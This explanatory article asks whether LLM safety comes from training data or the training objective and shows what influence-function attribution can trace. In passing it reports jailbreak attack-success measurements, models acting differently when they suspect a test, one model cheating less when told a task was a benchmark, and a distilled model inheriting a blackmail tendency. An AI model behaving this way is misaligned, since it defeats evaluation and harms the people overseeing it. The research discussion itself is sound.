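# Does safety robustness in language models come from the training data or the training objective? What attribution methods can show

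## Safety robustness and the three ways of training it

Safety robustness is the extent to which a language model keeps behaving safely when conditions differ from those of its training. A language model is a neural network that assigns probabilities to the next token (a word or part of a word) given the text so far. Chat assistants such as ChatGPT and Claude are language models that their developers have trained further to answer requests and decline harmful ones. This further training uses data, which consists of example requests and responses, and an objective, which is the quantity that training raises or lowers by adjusting the model's parameters. Either the data or the objective could explain why a model keeps refusing harmful requests under pressure, or why it stops. Developers need to know which is responsible because they would fix a data problem by filtering or rewriting examples,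 but an objective problem by changing the training algorithm.

Training data attribution methods estimate how a model's behavior would change if its training examples were changed. What they can trace depends on what counts as an example, which varies with the training objective.

### What the model receives at each stage

In pretraining, the longest stage, a model learns to predict the next token across a vast collection of web pages, papers and code. *Olmo 3* (Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues, 2025) describes a run of up to 5.9 trillion tokens. A collection that large includes forum posts where people ask for things like help breaking into a neighbor's email account, and the replies may be instructions, a joke or a rebuke. The model learns all of these as possible continuations, so the resulting base model will sometimes decline such a request and sometimes help. *Evaluation and Restoration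 of Safety in Reasoning-Tuned LLMs* (2026) reports that the 7-billion-parameter OLMo 3 base model gave unsafe answers 39.0% of the time on SORRY-Bench, a set of requests that a safe model should turn down.

Supervised fine-tuning (SFT) comes next. The developer pairs the request with a response worth copying, perhaps a short refusal and an offer to explain how people recover their own accounts, and trains the model to reproduce it. Vennemeyer, Pandey and colleagues (2026), in *Objective Matters*, write the loss for one example as

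$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{SFT}} = -\sum_{t=1}^{T} \log p_\theta(y_t \mid x, y_{<t})$$

Here $x$ is the request, $y$ is the response, made up of tokens $y_1$ to $y_T$, and $y_{<t}$ is the sequence of tokens before position $t$. The model's parameters are $\theta$, and $p_\theta$ is the probability that the model assigns to the correct token at position $t$. A token with probability 0.5 adds 0.69 to the loss and one with probability 0.01 adds 4.6, so the tokens with the lowest probability affect training most.

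So an SFT example is a prompt with a single response. The formula contains no other response, so the break-in instructions lose probability only because probabilities must sum to one. The formula also doesn't separate content from style. It includes the apology at the start of a refusal and the reason given later in the same sum, and treats them the same way.

Safety examples can be a small part of the SFT data. For the 7-billion-parameter OLMo 3 Think, a version that reasons at length before answering, about 90,000 of the 2.27 million SFT prompts (4%) come from three safety collections. DeepSeek R1, another developer's model, wrote the responses to these safety prompts.

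Preference training adds a comparison. In direct preference optimization (DPO), the model receives the same request with two responses, one chosen and one rejected. Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, give the loss as

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{DPO}} = -\mathbb{E}_{\mathcal{D}} \big[ \log \sigma \big( \beta \, ( m(y_w) - m(y_l) ) \big) \big], \qquad m(y) = \log \pi_\theta(y \mid x) - \log \pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)$$

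Here $y_w$ is the chosen (winning) response and $y_l$ is the rejected (losing) one. $\pi_\theta(y \mid x)$ is the probability that the model in training gives to a whole response, and $\pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)$ is the probability under a reference model, normally a frozen copy of the model after SFT. $\mathbb{E}$ is the average over the dataset $\mathcal{D}$ of such pairs. The function $\sigma$ maps any number to a value between 0 and 1, with $\sigma(0) = 0.5$. $m(y)$ measures how far training has moved a response's probability from its starting value, and $\beta$ is a positive constant that sets how much a given change counts.

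At the start the two models are identical, so $m(y)$ is zero for both responses and the loss is 0.69. If $\beta$ is 0.5 and training raises the log-probability of the refusal by 2 and lowers that of the break-in instructions by 2, the bracket holds $\log \sigma(2)$ and the loss falls to 0.13. The gradient also shrinks, because its weight on each pair depends on how wrongly the model still orders the two responses. Here the weight drops from 0.5 to 0.12. With a larger $\beta$, the loss and the weight fall this far after a smaller change in the log-probabilities, which keeps the model closer to the reference.

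The DPO loss depends only on the gap between the refusal and the harmful response. It can fall even when the refusal becomes less likely, as long as the probability of the harmful response drops faster, and the freed probability may go to some other response that is not in the data. In *Improving LLM Safety Alignment with Dual-Objective Optimization*, Zhao, Cai and colleagues (2025) analyze the gradient and conclude that DPO does more to suppress harmful responses than to build up refusals, which they see as a weakness.

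The training called "DPO" also differs somewhat between papers. Zhao and colleagues set $\beta$ to 0.5, while *WildTrace* (2026), which retrained OLMo 3 on its published data, sets it to 5. Vennemeyer and colleagues print the loss without the reference model, which may be shorthand or describe a different objective.

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) is older and takes more steps. The SFT model writes pairs of responses, people mark the one they prefer, and the developer fits a reward model $r_\phi$ to those choices. Under the usual assumption, the Bradley–Terry model, the chance that people prefer $y_1$ to $y_2$ is $\sigma(r(x, y_1) - r(x, y_2))$. The language model then trains on

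$$\max_{\pi_\theta} \; \mathbb{E}_{x \sim \mathcal{D},\, y \sim \pi_\theta(y \mid x)} \left[ r_\phi(x, y) \right] - \beta\, \mathbb{D}_{\text{KL}} \left[ \pi_\theta(y \mid x) \,\|\, \pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x) \right]$$

The first term is the average reward of responses that the model itself writes to prompts from $\mathcal{D}$. The second penalizes the model for diverging from the reference. $\mathbb{D}_{\text{KL}}$, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, is the average of $\log(\pi_\theta / \pi_{\text{ref}})$ over those same responses. It is zero when the model matches the reference and grows as the two diverge. $\beta$ sets how much extra reward is needed to justify a given divergence. Rafailov and colleagues explain that the penalty is needed because the reward model is accurate only for responses like those it learned from, and because without the penalty the language model may produce only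 a few high-scoring answers.

Each training example in this stage is a prompt without a response. Given the email request, the model might refuse on one attempt and partly comply on the next. The reward model scores both attempts, and training makes the higher-scoring one more likely. These responses are on-policy data, meaning that the model being trained generates them, so no dataset contains them beforehand. Tracing the resulting behavior to its source requires recording the responses during training or examining the human comparisons used to train the reward model.

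DPO is derived from the same objective as RLHF. Rafailov and colleagues start from the RLHF objective, whose exact solution is $\pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)\exp(r(x,y)/\beta)$ divided by a normalizing constant. They solve this for the reward and substitute the result into the Bradley–Terry formula, where the constant cancels, leaving the DPO loss. In theory, both methods therefore have the same optimum. In practice, DPO trains on a fixed dataset whose responses may come from any source. *Sycophantic Agreement Transfers with Neutral Data via Contrastive Preference Optimization* (2026) reports that most of the pairs in OLMo 3's DPO stage match a response from Qwen3-32B with one from the much smaller Qwen3-0.6B. Changing the objective thus tends to change the data too, as the next section discusses.

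Much current reinforcement learning is not strictly RLHF. Reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR) replaces the learned reward model with a rule-based check, such as whether a mathematical answer is correct, as *OLMo-Detect* (2026) explains. The OLMo models use RLVR as their last training stage. In the version that WildTrace ran, the model writes eight responses to each prompt and learns from the differences in their rewards, so a prompt whose responses all earn the same reward contributes nothing to training, even though it is in the dataset.

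### Three meanings of robustness, and how researchers measure them

"Robust" can mean that safe behavior generalizes to unfamiliar situations. A model that learned to refuse typed requests may later run as an agent, a system that carries out long tasks with software tools, and face choices that no training example resembled. Researchers test this with simulations. Some pose ethical dilemmas. For example, the model might manage a company's email and find evidence of fraud, or learn that its operators plan to replace it. *Eval-production behavior gaps in agent safety and the role of eval-awareness* (Hsu and Arnesen, OpenAI, 2026) uses long tasks in which the agent meets a warning, a restriction or an obstacle and has to decide what to do. The measure is the share of runs in which it acts acceptably.

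The word can also mean resistance to jailbreaks, which are prompts written to make a model comply with a request it would otherwise refuse. The standard measure is the attack success rate (ASR), the share of harmful requests or jailbreaks that the model answers harmfully, so a lower rate is safer. Test collections include SORRY-Bench, HarmBench and StrongREJECT. *A StrongREJECT for Empty Jailbreaks* (2024) introduced StrongREJECT together with an automated grader that accounts for both the model's willingness to answer and the usefulness of its answer.

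ASR depends on which attacks the testers try, and a low figure may reflect weak attacks. Another approach is to measure how much effort an expert needs to get past the safeguards. At the UK's AI Security Institute, the time testers needed to find a universal jailbreak, one that works across many requests, rose from minutes to several hours between model generations, according to the UK government's *Inaugural report pioneered by AI Security Institute gives clearest picture yet*. The testers could still get past the safeguards of every system they tested.

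Robustness to further training is a separate property. Developers and customers often fine-tune a finished model for a special purpose, which may weaken its refusals even when the new data is harmless. Researchers measure this by comparing the ASR before and after fine-tuning. Vennemeyer and colleagues fine-tuned chat models on material such as school mathematics problems and then tested them with five known jailbreaks from StrongREJECT. Such a test combines two kinds of robustness because it measures how well resistance to jailbreaks survives later fine-tuning. A model could do worse on it after fine-tuning and still refuse plain harmful requests as reliably as before.

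These safety scores mean little without a check on over-refusal, because a model that refuses every request has an ASR of zero. Zhao and colleagues use XSTest for this check. It contains harmless questions that resemble harmful ones, such as how to "kill" a computer process, and is used to measure how often the model refuses them.

### Why the measurements are imperfect

Few studies have people read thousands of responses, so another model usually judges whether an attack succeeded. These judges make mistakes and apply different criteria. The StrongREJECT paper found that earlier automated judges greatly overstated the success of jailbreaks compared with human raters. This is partly because jailbreaks that get past a model's safety training also tend to make it less capable, so it agrees to help but gives a useless answer. *An Empirical Measurement of Jailbreaking Evaluators* (2026) describes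 how much definitions of success still differ. One of the three criteria in a judge called JailbreakRadar is met if the response merely expresses willingness to help. Another judge, JADES, splits the harmful question into weighted sub-questions and grades the answer to each. ASRs from different studies are therefore hard to compare unless the studies used the same judge.

Refusal is also only one part of safety. In its June 2026 assessment of Claude Sonnet 5, Anthropic gave separate scores for resistance to misuse, risky actions the model takes on its own initiative, and sycophancy (telling users what they want to hear). The model resisted misuse better than the previous version did, but it was slightly more susceptible to harmful system prompts, the standing instructions an operator gives. Research that traces refusals to training data may explain little about the other behaviors.

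A newer difficulty is that models often suspect they are being tested. Anthropic's reviewers examined the internal activity of Claude Mythos 5.2 during simulated audits in late 2026. They judged that in 43% of transcripts the model was treating the situation as a test and that this shaped a substantive choice. In *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness*, cheema (2026) cites this figure from the company's report and criticizes Anthropic for hardly estimating in which direction, or by how much, the behavior changed.

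Tests may understate a model's safety in some settings and overstate it in others. Hsu and Arnesen compared six models in safety tests and in similar situations from real use, and all six did worse in the tests. Telling a model that it was being evaluated made no significant difference, but telling it what the evaluation measured did. Correct and incorrect descriptions moved the results substantially in opposite directions. In a small experiment presented as tentative, peralice (2026), in *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness*, found that Claude Fable 5.2 cheated far less on a task when an added line said that the task belonged to a benchmark of agent behavior. The two findings are compatible because that line revealed what was being tested as well as the fact that it was a test. Simulated dilemmas are especially prone to misstating safety because they depend on the model taking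 a fiction seriously. This also limits attribution methods, which can only explain the behavior that someone measured.

### Why open models carry most of the research

To trace a behavior to training data, a researcher needs the data. Companies such as OpenAI and Anthropic publish neither the data nor the parameters of their leading models. Many others, including the developers of Qwen and Gemma, release the parameters but not the full training data. The OLMo family, from the Allen Institute for AI, is one of the few exceptions. For OLMo 3, which comes in sizes of 7 and 32 billion parameters, Ettinger and colleagues released the data for every stage, the training code and the intermediate checkpoints (saved copies of the model). Three lines of post-training start from the base model: Think; Instruct, which answers directly; and RL-Zero, which goes straight to reinforcement learning without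 SFT. *Represented but misread* (2026) cites this openness as its reason for including OLMo and Apertus, another fully open family, because it lets researchers follow a change from one checkpoint to the next.

Published data also lets outsiders change part of the training and rerun it. *How I Aligned Your Model* (2026), a study of multilingual safety training, took OLMo 3's Instruct data, removed one safety collection and every reply that opens with a refusal, and used the rest as general instruction data in its own fine-tuning. Such experiments nearly always alter the later stages because pretraining takes far more compute. Producing the 32-billion-parameter Think model took about 56 days on a cluster of up to 1,024 GPUs, and pretraining took up roughly 47 of those days. WildTrace's DPO run on the 7-billion-parameter model needed eight GPUs.

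Most of this work uses models of around 7 billion parameters, which are much smaller and less capable than the systems whose safety matters most, and may generalize differently. OLMo also learned some of its refusals from another model, because DeepSeek R1 wrote the safety responses in the Think data. An attribution method that traces a refusal to one of those examples shows where OLMo learned it, but the training that first produced it in R1 remains unpublished.

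## What it means to say that the data, and not the objective, is the cause

Saying that a model resists jailbreaks because of its training data is a counterfactual claim that it would have resisted fewer of them if it had been trained on different examples with the same objective. Crediting the objective makes the same kind of claim about changing the loss while keeping the examples. A researcher can test each claim by changing only that factor, but neither comparison shows whether the effect of the data depends on the objective. To measure that interaction, the researcher also has to change both and calculate the difference between the joint effect and the sum of the separate effects.

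Whether particular training examples caused a behavior can depend on whether the alternative is different examples or none. Google DeepMind's *Why do naive SFT filters for safety properties fail* describes fine-tuning a pretrained Gemini 3 Flash on 10,000 prompts from OLMo 3's SFT data. When Gemini 3.1 Pro wrote the responses, the model tended to doubt that the year was 2026. For 734 of the prompts, a response mentioned a date. Replacing Gemini 3.1 Pro's responses to those prompts with the ones published in OLMo's data removed the doubt, but dropping the prompts altogether had almost no effect.

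### A worked example

Suppose a developer has two safety datasets, A and B, and trains the same base model four times. These attack success rates are invented:

| | SFT | DPO |
|---|---|---|
| Data A | 30% | 20% |
| Data B | 10% | 8% |

Moving from A to B lowers the ASR by 20 points under SFT and by 12 under DPO, so the average data effect is −16 points. Moving from SFT to DPO lowers it by 10 points with A and by 2 with B, an average objective effect of −6. The interaction is the difference between the objective's two effects:

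$$(8 - 10) - (20 - 30) = 8$$

If the effects of the two changes added up, data B with DPO would have an ASR of 30 − 20 − 10 = 0%. The actual ASR is 8%.

For these four models, it is fair to say that the data matters more than the objective. But the −16 applies only to the contrast between A and B. If the two datasets had shared most of their examples, the data effect would probably have been close to zero and the objective would have looked dominant. The size of the interaction also depends on the scale. In points, DPO helps five times as much with A as with B. The gap is much smaller in proportional terms, since DPO prevents a third of the successful attacks with A and a fifth with B. DPO has less room to lower the ASR with B because few attacks succeed there to begin with.

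Suppose the developer trains only the model in the top left cell and computes attribution scores for it. At best, the scores predict what SFT would produce from other data, including the fall from 30% to 10%. They contain no information about the DPO column, because the whole calculation uses the SFT loss. If DPO had produced an ASR of 5% with both datasets, every score would be the same, but the ranking of the two causes would be reversed, with an average data effect of −10 points and an average objective effect of −15.

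### Where the two factors are hard to separate

The table applies only if the developer can change one factor without changing the other, which is often impossible with real objectives. For example, DPO requires a rejected response for every prompt, but the SFT loss has no term for one. Leaving the rejected responses out gives the SFT run less information than the DPO run, while including them as responses to copy would train the model to produce them.

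Vennemeyer and colleagues describe their data as identical across the six objectives they compared. However, DPO and ORPO (odds ratio preference optimization, which adds a preference term to the SFT loss) used unsafe responses as rejected examples, while SFT had no rejected examples. Two other methods change the prompts. Inoculation prompting adds an explicit request for bad behavior to half of the prompts, and conditional fine-tuning adds a control token at the start that marks the example as safe or unsafe. If one of these methods yields a lower ASR than SFT, the loss or the additional text may be responsible.

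How much the rejected responses matter is unsettled. *What Matters in Data for DPO?* (2025) argues that the quality of the chosen responses limits what DPO can achieve, and that once the two responses differ enough, making the rejected one worse adds little. *Rethinking DPO* (2025) points out that the logarithm in the loss gives the rejected response disproportionate weight. For example, lowering a probability from 10% to 5% changes its logarithm as much as raising it from 10% to 20%. Both can be true, since a rejected response may drive much of the update even if its exact quality hardly matters. Running DPO twice, once with unsafe rejected responses and once with harmless but unhelpful ones, would keep the loss the same, so any difference would come from the unsafe text.

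RLHF raises another problem. A researcher can fix the prompts and the reward model, but the model's responses follow from the objective, so the objective acts partly through the data. Chen, Razin and colleagues (2025), in *Retaining by Doing*, studied this for forgetting, the loss of earlier abilities during further training. They measured it on a set of tasks that included two safety collections. Their reinforcement learning method was GRPO (group relative policy optimization), which samples several responses to a prompt and compares their rewards. They list three differences between GRPO and SFT:

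- GRPO trains on responses from the current model.
- It usually penalizes divergence from the starting model.
- It weights each response by its advantage, which is how far its reward lies above or below the group's average.

They then tested these differences one at a time. After SFT on a larger model's answers to general-knowledge questions, Llama 3.1 8B lost an average of 38.5 points of accuracy on the other tasks. GRPO caused no loss, and neither did REINFORCE, an older method without the advantage estimate. Removing the penalty changed little in most runs. That left on-policy data as the explanation, and two further experiments supported it. SFT caused much less forgetting when the model wrote new responses at the start of each pass through the data, and also when it trained on responses saved from a reinforcement learning run. These averages combine safety with mathematics and other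 skills, so they don't show the effect on refusals alone. They show that a benefit seen with one objective can be reproduced with another by changing the training data.

Keeping the examples fixed also means keeping their number fixed. In *Rethinking "RL Generalizes, SFT Memorizes"*, Hou, Zhang and colleagues (2026) trained Qwen2.5-7B on mathematics problems and tested it on other kinds of reasoning. With one correct response per prompt, SFT generalized worse than reinforcement learning, which used eight responses per prompt. When they gave SFT as many responses as reinforcement learning had used, it generalized as well or better. There were about 138,000 of these responses, and some 98,000 ended in a wrong answer. At least for reasoning, the apparent effect of the objective was largely due to the amount of data.

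### When SFT and reinforcement learning are the same update

In one special case the two objectives coincide. Let the reward $r(y)$ be 1 for an acceptable response and 0 for any other, and let $\rho(\theta)$ be the chance that the model's response earns a 1. Reinforcement learning follows the gradient of $\rho$, called the policy gradient. Since $\nabla \pi = \pi \nabla \log \pi$, and leaving out the prompt to keep the notation short,

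$$\nabla_\theta\, \rho(\theta) = \sum_y r(y)\, \nabla_\theta\, \pi_\theta(y) = \sum_y r(y)\, \pi_\theta(y)\, \nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(y)$$

Now suppose that the developer samples responses from the current model, whose parameters are $\theta_0$, throws away those with reward 0 and runs SFT on the rest. Among the accepted responses, $y$ occurs with frequency $r(y)\,\pi_{\theta_0}(y)/\rho(\theta_0)$. The SFT loss is therefore

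$$\ell(\theta) = -\sum_y \frac{r(y)\, \pi_{\theta_0}(y)}{\rho(\theta_0)} \log \pi_\theta(y)$$

Differentiating this at $\theta = \theta_0$ and comparing it with the policy gradient gives

$$-\nabla_\theta\, \ell(\theta)\big|_{\theta_0} = \frac{1}{\rho(\theta_0)}\, \nabla_\theta\, \rho(\theta)\big|_{\theta_0}$$

The two updates point in the same direction. If one response in five is acceptable, the SFT gradient is five times as large, and a smaller step size cancels the difference.

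Russo (2026) proves this identity in *Success Conditioning as Policy Improvement* and explains that it holds only for one update on fresh samples. After that update the model has changed, but the samples still come from the old model. Further steps on the same batch pull the model toward the old model's accepted responses and no longer follow the gradient of $\rho$.

The equivalence has other limits. According to *GFT* (2026), SFT on responses written by a person or another model matches a policy gradient only when each sample is weighted by $1/\pi_\theta(y \mid x)$. A refusal that the model would write once in a thousand attempts has a weight of 1,000. GRPO also uses rejected responses, and *RL in Name Only?* (2025) describes its update, for rewards of 0 or 1, as weighted supervised learning on both accepted and rejected ones. RLHF usually has a graded reward and the divergence penalty too,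 so it differs even more from plain SFT.

Within these limits, the question of whether the data or the objective produced a change has no answer, because "SFT on accepted samples" and "reinforcement learning" are two names for the same update. *Tapered Off-Policy REINFORCE* (2025) treats ordinary SFT as the case where every example has a reward of 1 and the responses come from a fixed source independent of the model. *On-Policy Supervised Fine-Tuning for Efficient Reasoning* (2026) simplifies GRPO until its gradient has the same form as that of SFT. The remaining difference is that the model keeps generating new responses. Reporting who wrote the responses in a safety experiment, when, and how they were selected is therefore more informative than reporting only the name of the algorithm.

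### An earlier objective inside the data

SFT data often comes from a model already trained with reinforcement learning. OLMo 3 Think, for example, was trained on safety responses from DeepSeek R1. If a researcher replaced those responses and OLMo's refusals weakened, the researcher could correctly conclude that the data was a cause. But the responses may have been good examples only because of the objective used to train R1.

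The Gemini experiments show behavior passing between models in this way. Gemini 3 Flash kept two traits, the doubt about the date and a tendency to blackmail in a contrived test scenario, when it trained on Gemini 3.1 Pro's responses to OLMo's prompts. It did not keep them when it trained on the responses in OLMo's own data or on responses from Kimi K2.5 or GLM 5.1. The scores broadly followed those of the model that had written the responses. Google DeepMind's researchers conclude that a behavior is easier to pass on once a model has acquired it, for example through reinforcement learning. Hou and colleagues found something similar for reasoning. Responses from a version of Qwen2.5-7B trained with reinforcement learning made better SFT data for the original model than responses from the larger Qwen3-14B.

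Anyone making a causal claim therefore has to specify how far back it goes. The data may be the cause within the last training run, but the objective may be the cause one model earlier. Similarly, Google DeepMind's *SFT drives Gemini's safety properties* attributes most of those properties to pretraining and SFT combined, which is a finding about training stages rather than an objective.

### Content, style and source

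"The data" also covers several things that can vary separately. The content of a response is what it does, what it claims and the reasons it gives. Its style is its form, including tone, length and layout. Its source is the person or model that wrote it. Changing the source usually changes the content and style too, often in ways no one has listed.

*More is Less* (Wang, Chen and colleagues, 2025) varied which models wrote the training responses while keeping DPO and 10,000 safety prompts fixed. In one condition, the model being trained wrote several responses to each prompt, and a reward model picked the best as chosen and the worst as rejected. In others, GPT-4o or a larger open model wrote the chosen response and the model being trained wrote the rejected one. Across six models of 7 to 8 billion parameters, the self-written pairs gave the lowest attack success rate (ASR), and using a stronger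 model's responses as the chosen ones gave some of the highest. The source of the responses made little difference on general benchmarks.

Wang and colleagues attribute the poor safety results to style. With GPT-4o's responses, the DPO loss fell almost to zero within a few steps, and a simple linear classifier could easily tell chosen from rejected responses. The model could therefore reduce the loss by learning to sound like GPT-4o, without learning which requests to refuse. That is plausible, but GPT-4o's responses also differ in content, and the classifier may rely on either style or content. The experiment shows that the source of the responses matters, but it doesn't isolate style as the reason.

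Content and style are also hard to separate, for example in the reason that a refusal gives. Kim and Kim (2026), in *Refuse without Refusal*, split safety responses into a stock refusal ("I'm sorry, but I can't help with that") and an explanation of why the request is a problem. They ran SFT on different versions of the same 256 safety examples, mixed with 1,024 general ones. Llama-3.1-8B answered 39% of XSTest's harmless but dangerous-sounding questions when the examples contained both parts, and 71% when they contained only the explanation. It complied with 2% of the plain harmful requests in AdvBench either way, though on a second collection compliance rose from 2% to 6% with explanations alone. Average attack success on four harder safety benchmarks was about the same, at 21% and 20%.

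Under the definition above, the explanation is content, but removing either part also changes the response's length and opening words, which are style. Kim and Kim's other variants help separate the two. Moving the refusal sentence from the beginning to the end barely changed the content but raised the share of harmless questions answered from 39% to 60%, so style alone had a large effect. Content also mattered, since explanations that named the particular request gave 80%, compared with 66% for explanations that referred only to "this kind of behavior". An explanation that would fit any harmful request is close to a stock phrase, and a model could learn it as one. Describing the exact edit an experiment made is therefore safer than relying on the label "content" or "style".

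### What pretraining already supplied

Some of the safety credited to the data or objective of fine-tuning may already be present in the base model. In *SafeEvo*, Yu, Huang and colleagues (2026) gave harmful requests to three models that had only been pretrained. Mistral-7B refused 16% of them, Qwen-2.5-7B 35% and Llama-3-8B 48%. Changes to pretraining can also make a base model safer. In *Beyond Safe Data* (2026), adding reflections on safety to the pretraining text cut the attack success rate on a jailbreak test from 9.9% to 2.9% in one version and 1.0% in another, before any supervised fine-tuning. Pretraining has its own data and objective, so the original question applies to it too. It counts as a third candidate because nearly all experiments on fine-tuning hold it constant.

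Elicitation is fine-tuning that brings out behavior the model already had, as opposed to teaching it something new. The two are hard to tell apart from outside. Donoway, Joren and colleagues (2026), in *Excess Description Length of Learning Generalizable Predictors*, note that a hidden ability and a missing one can produce identical results before fine-tuning. They propose measuring how much the model has to absorb from the data:

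$$\text{EDL} = \sum_{i=1}^{n} \left[ \ell(\theta_{i-1}; x_i, y_i) - L_{\text{test}}(\theta^*) \right]$$

The first term is the loss on example $i$ just before the model trains on it, and $L_{\text{test}}(\theta^*)$ is the finished model's average loss on new examples. For example, suppose two hypothetical models both start at a loss of 3 and finish at 1. One drops to 1 after ten examples, for a total of about 20, while the other improves steadily over 1,000 examples, for a total of about 1,000. The small total suggests elicitation, although a quick early drop can also mean the model has only learned the answer format.

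Li and Liu (2026), in *On Distinguishing Capability Elicitation from Capability Creation in Post-Training*, argue that the labels SFT and RL do not settle which of the two has happened. What counts for them is whether the base model could already produce the behavior with a realistic number of attempts. They also show how strongly the starting point affects the result. At the optimum of the RLHF objective, with $p_0$ as the base model and $R$ as the reward, the relative probability of two responses is

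$$\log \frac{q(y_a \mid x)}{q(y_b \mid x)} = \log \frac{p_0(y_a \mid x)}{p_0(y_b \mid x)} + \frac{R(x, y_a) - R(x, y_b)}{\beta}$$

Suppose that refusing and complying are the only two responses, and the last term favors refusal by 4. A base model that refuses 10% of the time ends up refusing 86% of the time, while one that starts at 0.1% ends up at 5%. The prompts, the reward and the objective are the same in both cases, and only pretraining differs. Li and Liu add that a comparison of SFT with RL is ill-defined unless it specifies where the SFT responses came from.

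### Why high influence does not rule out the objective

An influence score estimates how a model's behavior would change if one training example counted slightly more. It is tempting to go from high scores to a verdict on the cause:

1. Certain refusal examples have high influence on the model's refusals under jailbreaks.
2. High influence means that retraining without those examples, with the same objective, would make the model refuse less.
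3. If so, those examples are a cause of its robustness to jailbreaks.
4. If the examples are a cause, the objective is not.
5. Therefore the data, and not the objective, explains the robustness.

Premise 1 depends on what the researcher measured, since a score for the probability of one particular refusal is not a score for the attack success rate. Premise 2 is about how accurate the estimates are, which retraining can test. Premise 3 is reasonable, but it doesn't establish whether the data's content, style or source caused the effect.

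Premise 4 fails, even if the other three are correct. In the invented table, replacing data A with B under SFT lowers the ASR by 20 points, so the examples are a cause. Replacing SFT with DPO on data A lowers it by 10 points, so the objective is a cause too. To exclude the objective, the argument would need the premise that training on the same examples with another objective leaves the ASR unchanged. Influence scores computed under a single objective cannot support that premise.

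Low attribution scores don't show that the objective is the cause, either. Suppose a few hundred refusals are enough to bring out behavior the base model already had, and the dataset contains 10,000. Removing any one refusal changes almost nothing, so each has a score near zero, but removing all of them could leave the model much less safe. Google DeepMind's researchers give this as a reason that attribution methods that simulate small removals suit behavior that depends on a few examples, but can miss behavior that any large enough part of the data would produce.

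## Influence functions: what the score of one example measures

Influence functions estimate the effect of giving one training example slightly more weight, without retraining the model. The idea comes from 1970s statistics, and machine learning researchers adopted it for neural networks in 2017. *Studying Large Language Model Generalization with Influence Functions* (Grosse, Bae and colleagues, 2023) extended it to language models of up to 52 billion parameters. The largest model it had been applied to before had 300 million.

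### From one example's weight to the model's behavior

Let $\ell(z, \theta)$ be the loss on a training example $z$ when the model's parameters are $\theta$. Training on $N$ examples minimizes the average loss

$$J(\theta) = \frac{1}{N} \sum_{i=1}^{N} \ell(z_i, \theta)$$

and, in the ideal case, ends at the minimum $\theta^\star$. Now suppose one example $z$ receives a small extra weight $\epsilon$. The minimum moves to

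$$\theta(\epsilon) = \arg\min_\theta \; J(\theta) + \epsilon\, \ell(z, \theta)$$

The gradient is zero at a minimum, so $\nabla J(\theta(\epsilon)) + \epsilon\, \nabla \ell(z, \theta(\epsilon)) = 0$ for every small $\epsilon$. Differentiating this equation with respect to $\epsilon$, and then setting $\epsilon$ to zero, gives the change in the parameters:

$$H\, \frac{d\theta}{d\epsilon} + \nabla \ell(z, \theta^\star) = 0 \quad\Rightarrow\quad \frac{d\theta}{d\epsilon} = -H^{-1} \nabla \ell(z, \theta^\star)$$

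$H$ is the Hessian, the matrix of second derivatives of $J$ at $\theta^\star$. It describes how sharply the average loss curves in each direction. The example's gradient pushes the parameters, and they move farther in directions where the loss curves less. Multiplying the gradient by $H^{-1}$ accounts for this.

The last step goes from parameters to behavior. Let $f(\theta)$ be any quantity that varies smoothly with the parameters, such as the log-probability of a particular refusal. By the chain rule, the influence of $z$ on $f$ is

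$$\mathcal{I}_f(z) = -\nabla f(\theta^\star)^\top H^{-1}\, \nabla \ell(z, \theta^\star)$$

Removing the example changes its weight by $-1/N$, so the predicted change in $f$ is $-\mathcal{I}_f(z)/N$. If $f$ is the log-probability of a refusal, a positive score means that removing the example would make the refusal less likely. Some papers define $f$ as a loss or score the removal directly, which reverses the sign. To estimate the effect of rewriting a response, a researcher can subtract the old version's score from the new version's.

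The attack success rate (ASR) cannot serve as $f$ because it counts judged responses, which gives no useful gradient. Most studies use the log-probability of one fixed response. If that response is a refusal, the score may miss refusals worded differently. The Concept Influence method instead uses the output of a probe on the model's activations as $f$.

### The same example under two objectives

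A one-parameter model shows how much the score depends on the objective. The model summarizes four data points, 0, 0, 0 and 1, with one number $\theta$.

With the squared loss $\ell = \tfrac{1}{2}(\theta - x)^2$, the best $\theta$ is the mean, 0.25. Removing the 1 leaves three zeros, so the mean falls to 0, a change of −0.25. For the influence estimate, the Hessian is 1 and the gradient of the loss on the 1 is $0.25 - 1 = -0.75$. Therefore $d\theta/d\epsilon = 0.75$, and setting $\epsilon = -1/4$ gives a predicted change of −0.1875.

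The estimate is too small because it uses the curvature of the full dataset. Removing the 1 leaves three of the four terms, so the curvature falls to 0.75. Dividing −0.1875 by 0.75 gives the correct −0.25. With $N$ examples, the estimate for a mean is too small by a fraction $1/N$, which is a quarter here and negligible for a million examples.

With the absolute loss $\ell = |\theta - x|$, the best $\theta$ is the median, 0. Removing the 1 leaves the median at 0, so the example has no effect. The formula fails here because the absolute loss has a corner at 0 and therefore no second derivative there. But we can still find the influence by reweighting the 1 directly. The best $\theta$ stays at 0 as long as the extra weight is below 0.5, so the influence is exactly zero.

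So the number 1 is the most influential example under one objective and has no influence under the other, although the data are identical. The loss enters the formula through the example's gradient, the Hessian and the point $\theta^\star$ at which both are evaluated. Scores computed for an SFT run therefore do not carry over to a DPO run on the same conversations.

### Making the calculation affordable

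The Hessian has one row and one column for every parameter. For a model with 7 billion parameters, that is about $5 \times 10^{19}$ entries, so the matrix is too large to store, let alone invert. Training also rarely stops at a true minimum, so the Hessian may have directions of zero or negative curvature, for which the derivation does not hold.

Grosse and colleagues use the usual remedy of replacing $H$ with $G + \lambda I$. $G$ is the Gauss–Newton matrix, which approximates the Hessian by treating the model's outputs as linear in its parameters and never has negative curvature. The damping term $\lambda I$ adds a small constant curvature in every direction so that the inverse exists. They then multiply the inverse by $\nabla f$ once per query and take the dot product of the result with each training gradient. With this order of calculation, influence functions take much less computation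 than retraining, but they still require a gradient for every training example under consideration.

The methods differ mainly in how they approximate the curvature:

- Gradient similarity ignores it. The score is the dot product or cosine of the two gradients, as if every direction were equally curved.
- TrackStar, from *Scalable Influence and Fact Tracing for Large Language Model Pretraining* (2024), first compresses each gradient to a shorter vector. It then estimates the curvature from the correlations among the compressed gradients, which takes a single pass over the data. This was cheap enough to score all 365 million passages in the pretraining data of an 8-billion-parameter model.
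- LiSSA approaches the answer step by step. Each step costs at least as much as computing a gradient, and an accurate result can take thousands.
- EK-FAC exploits the structure of the network, as follows.

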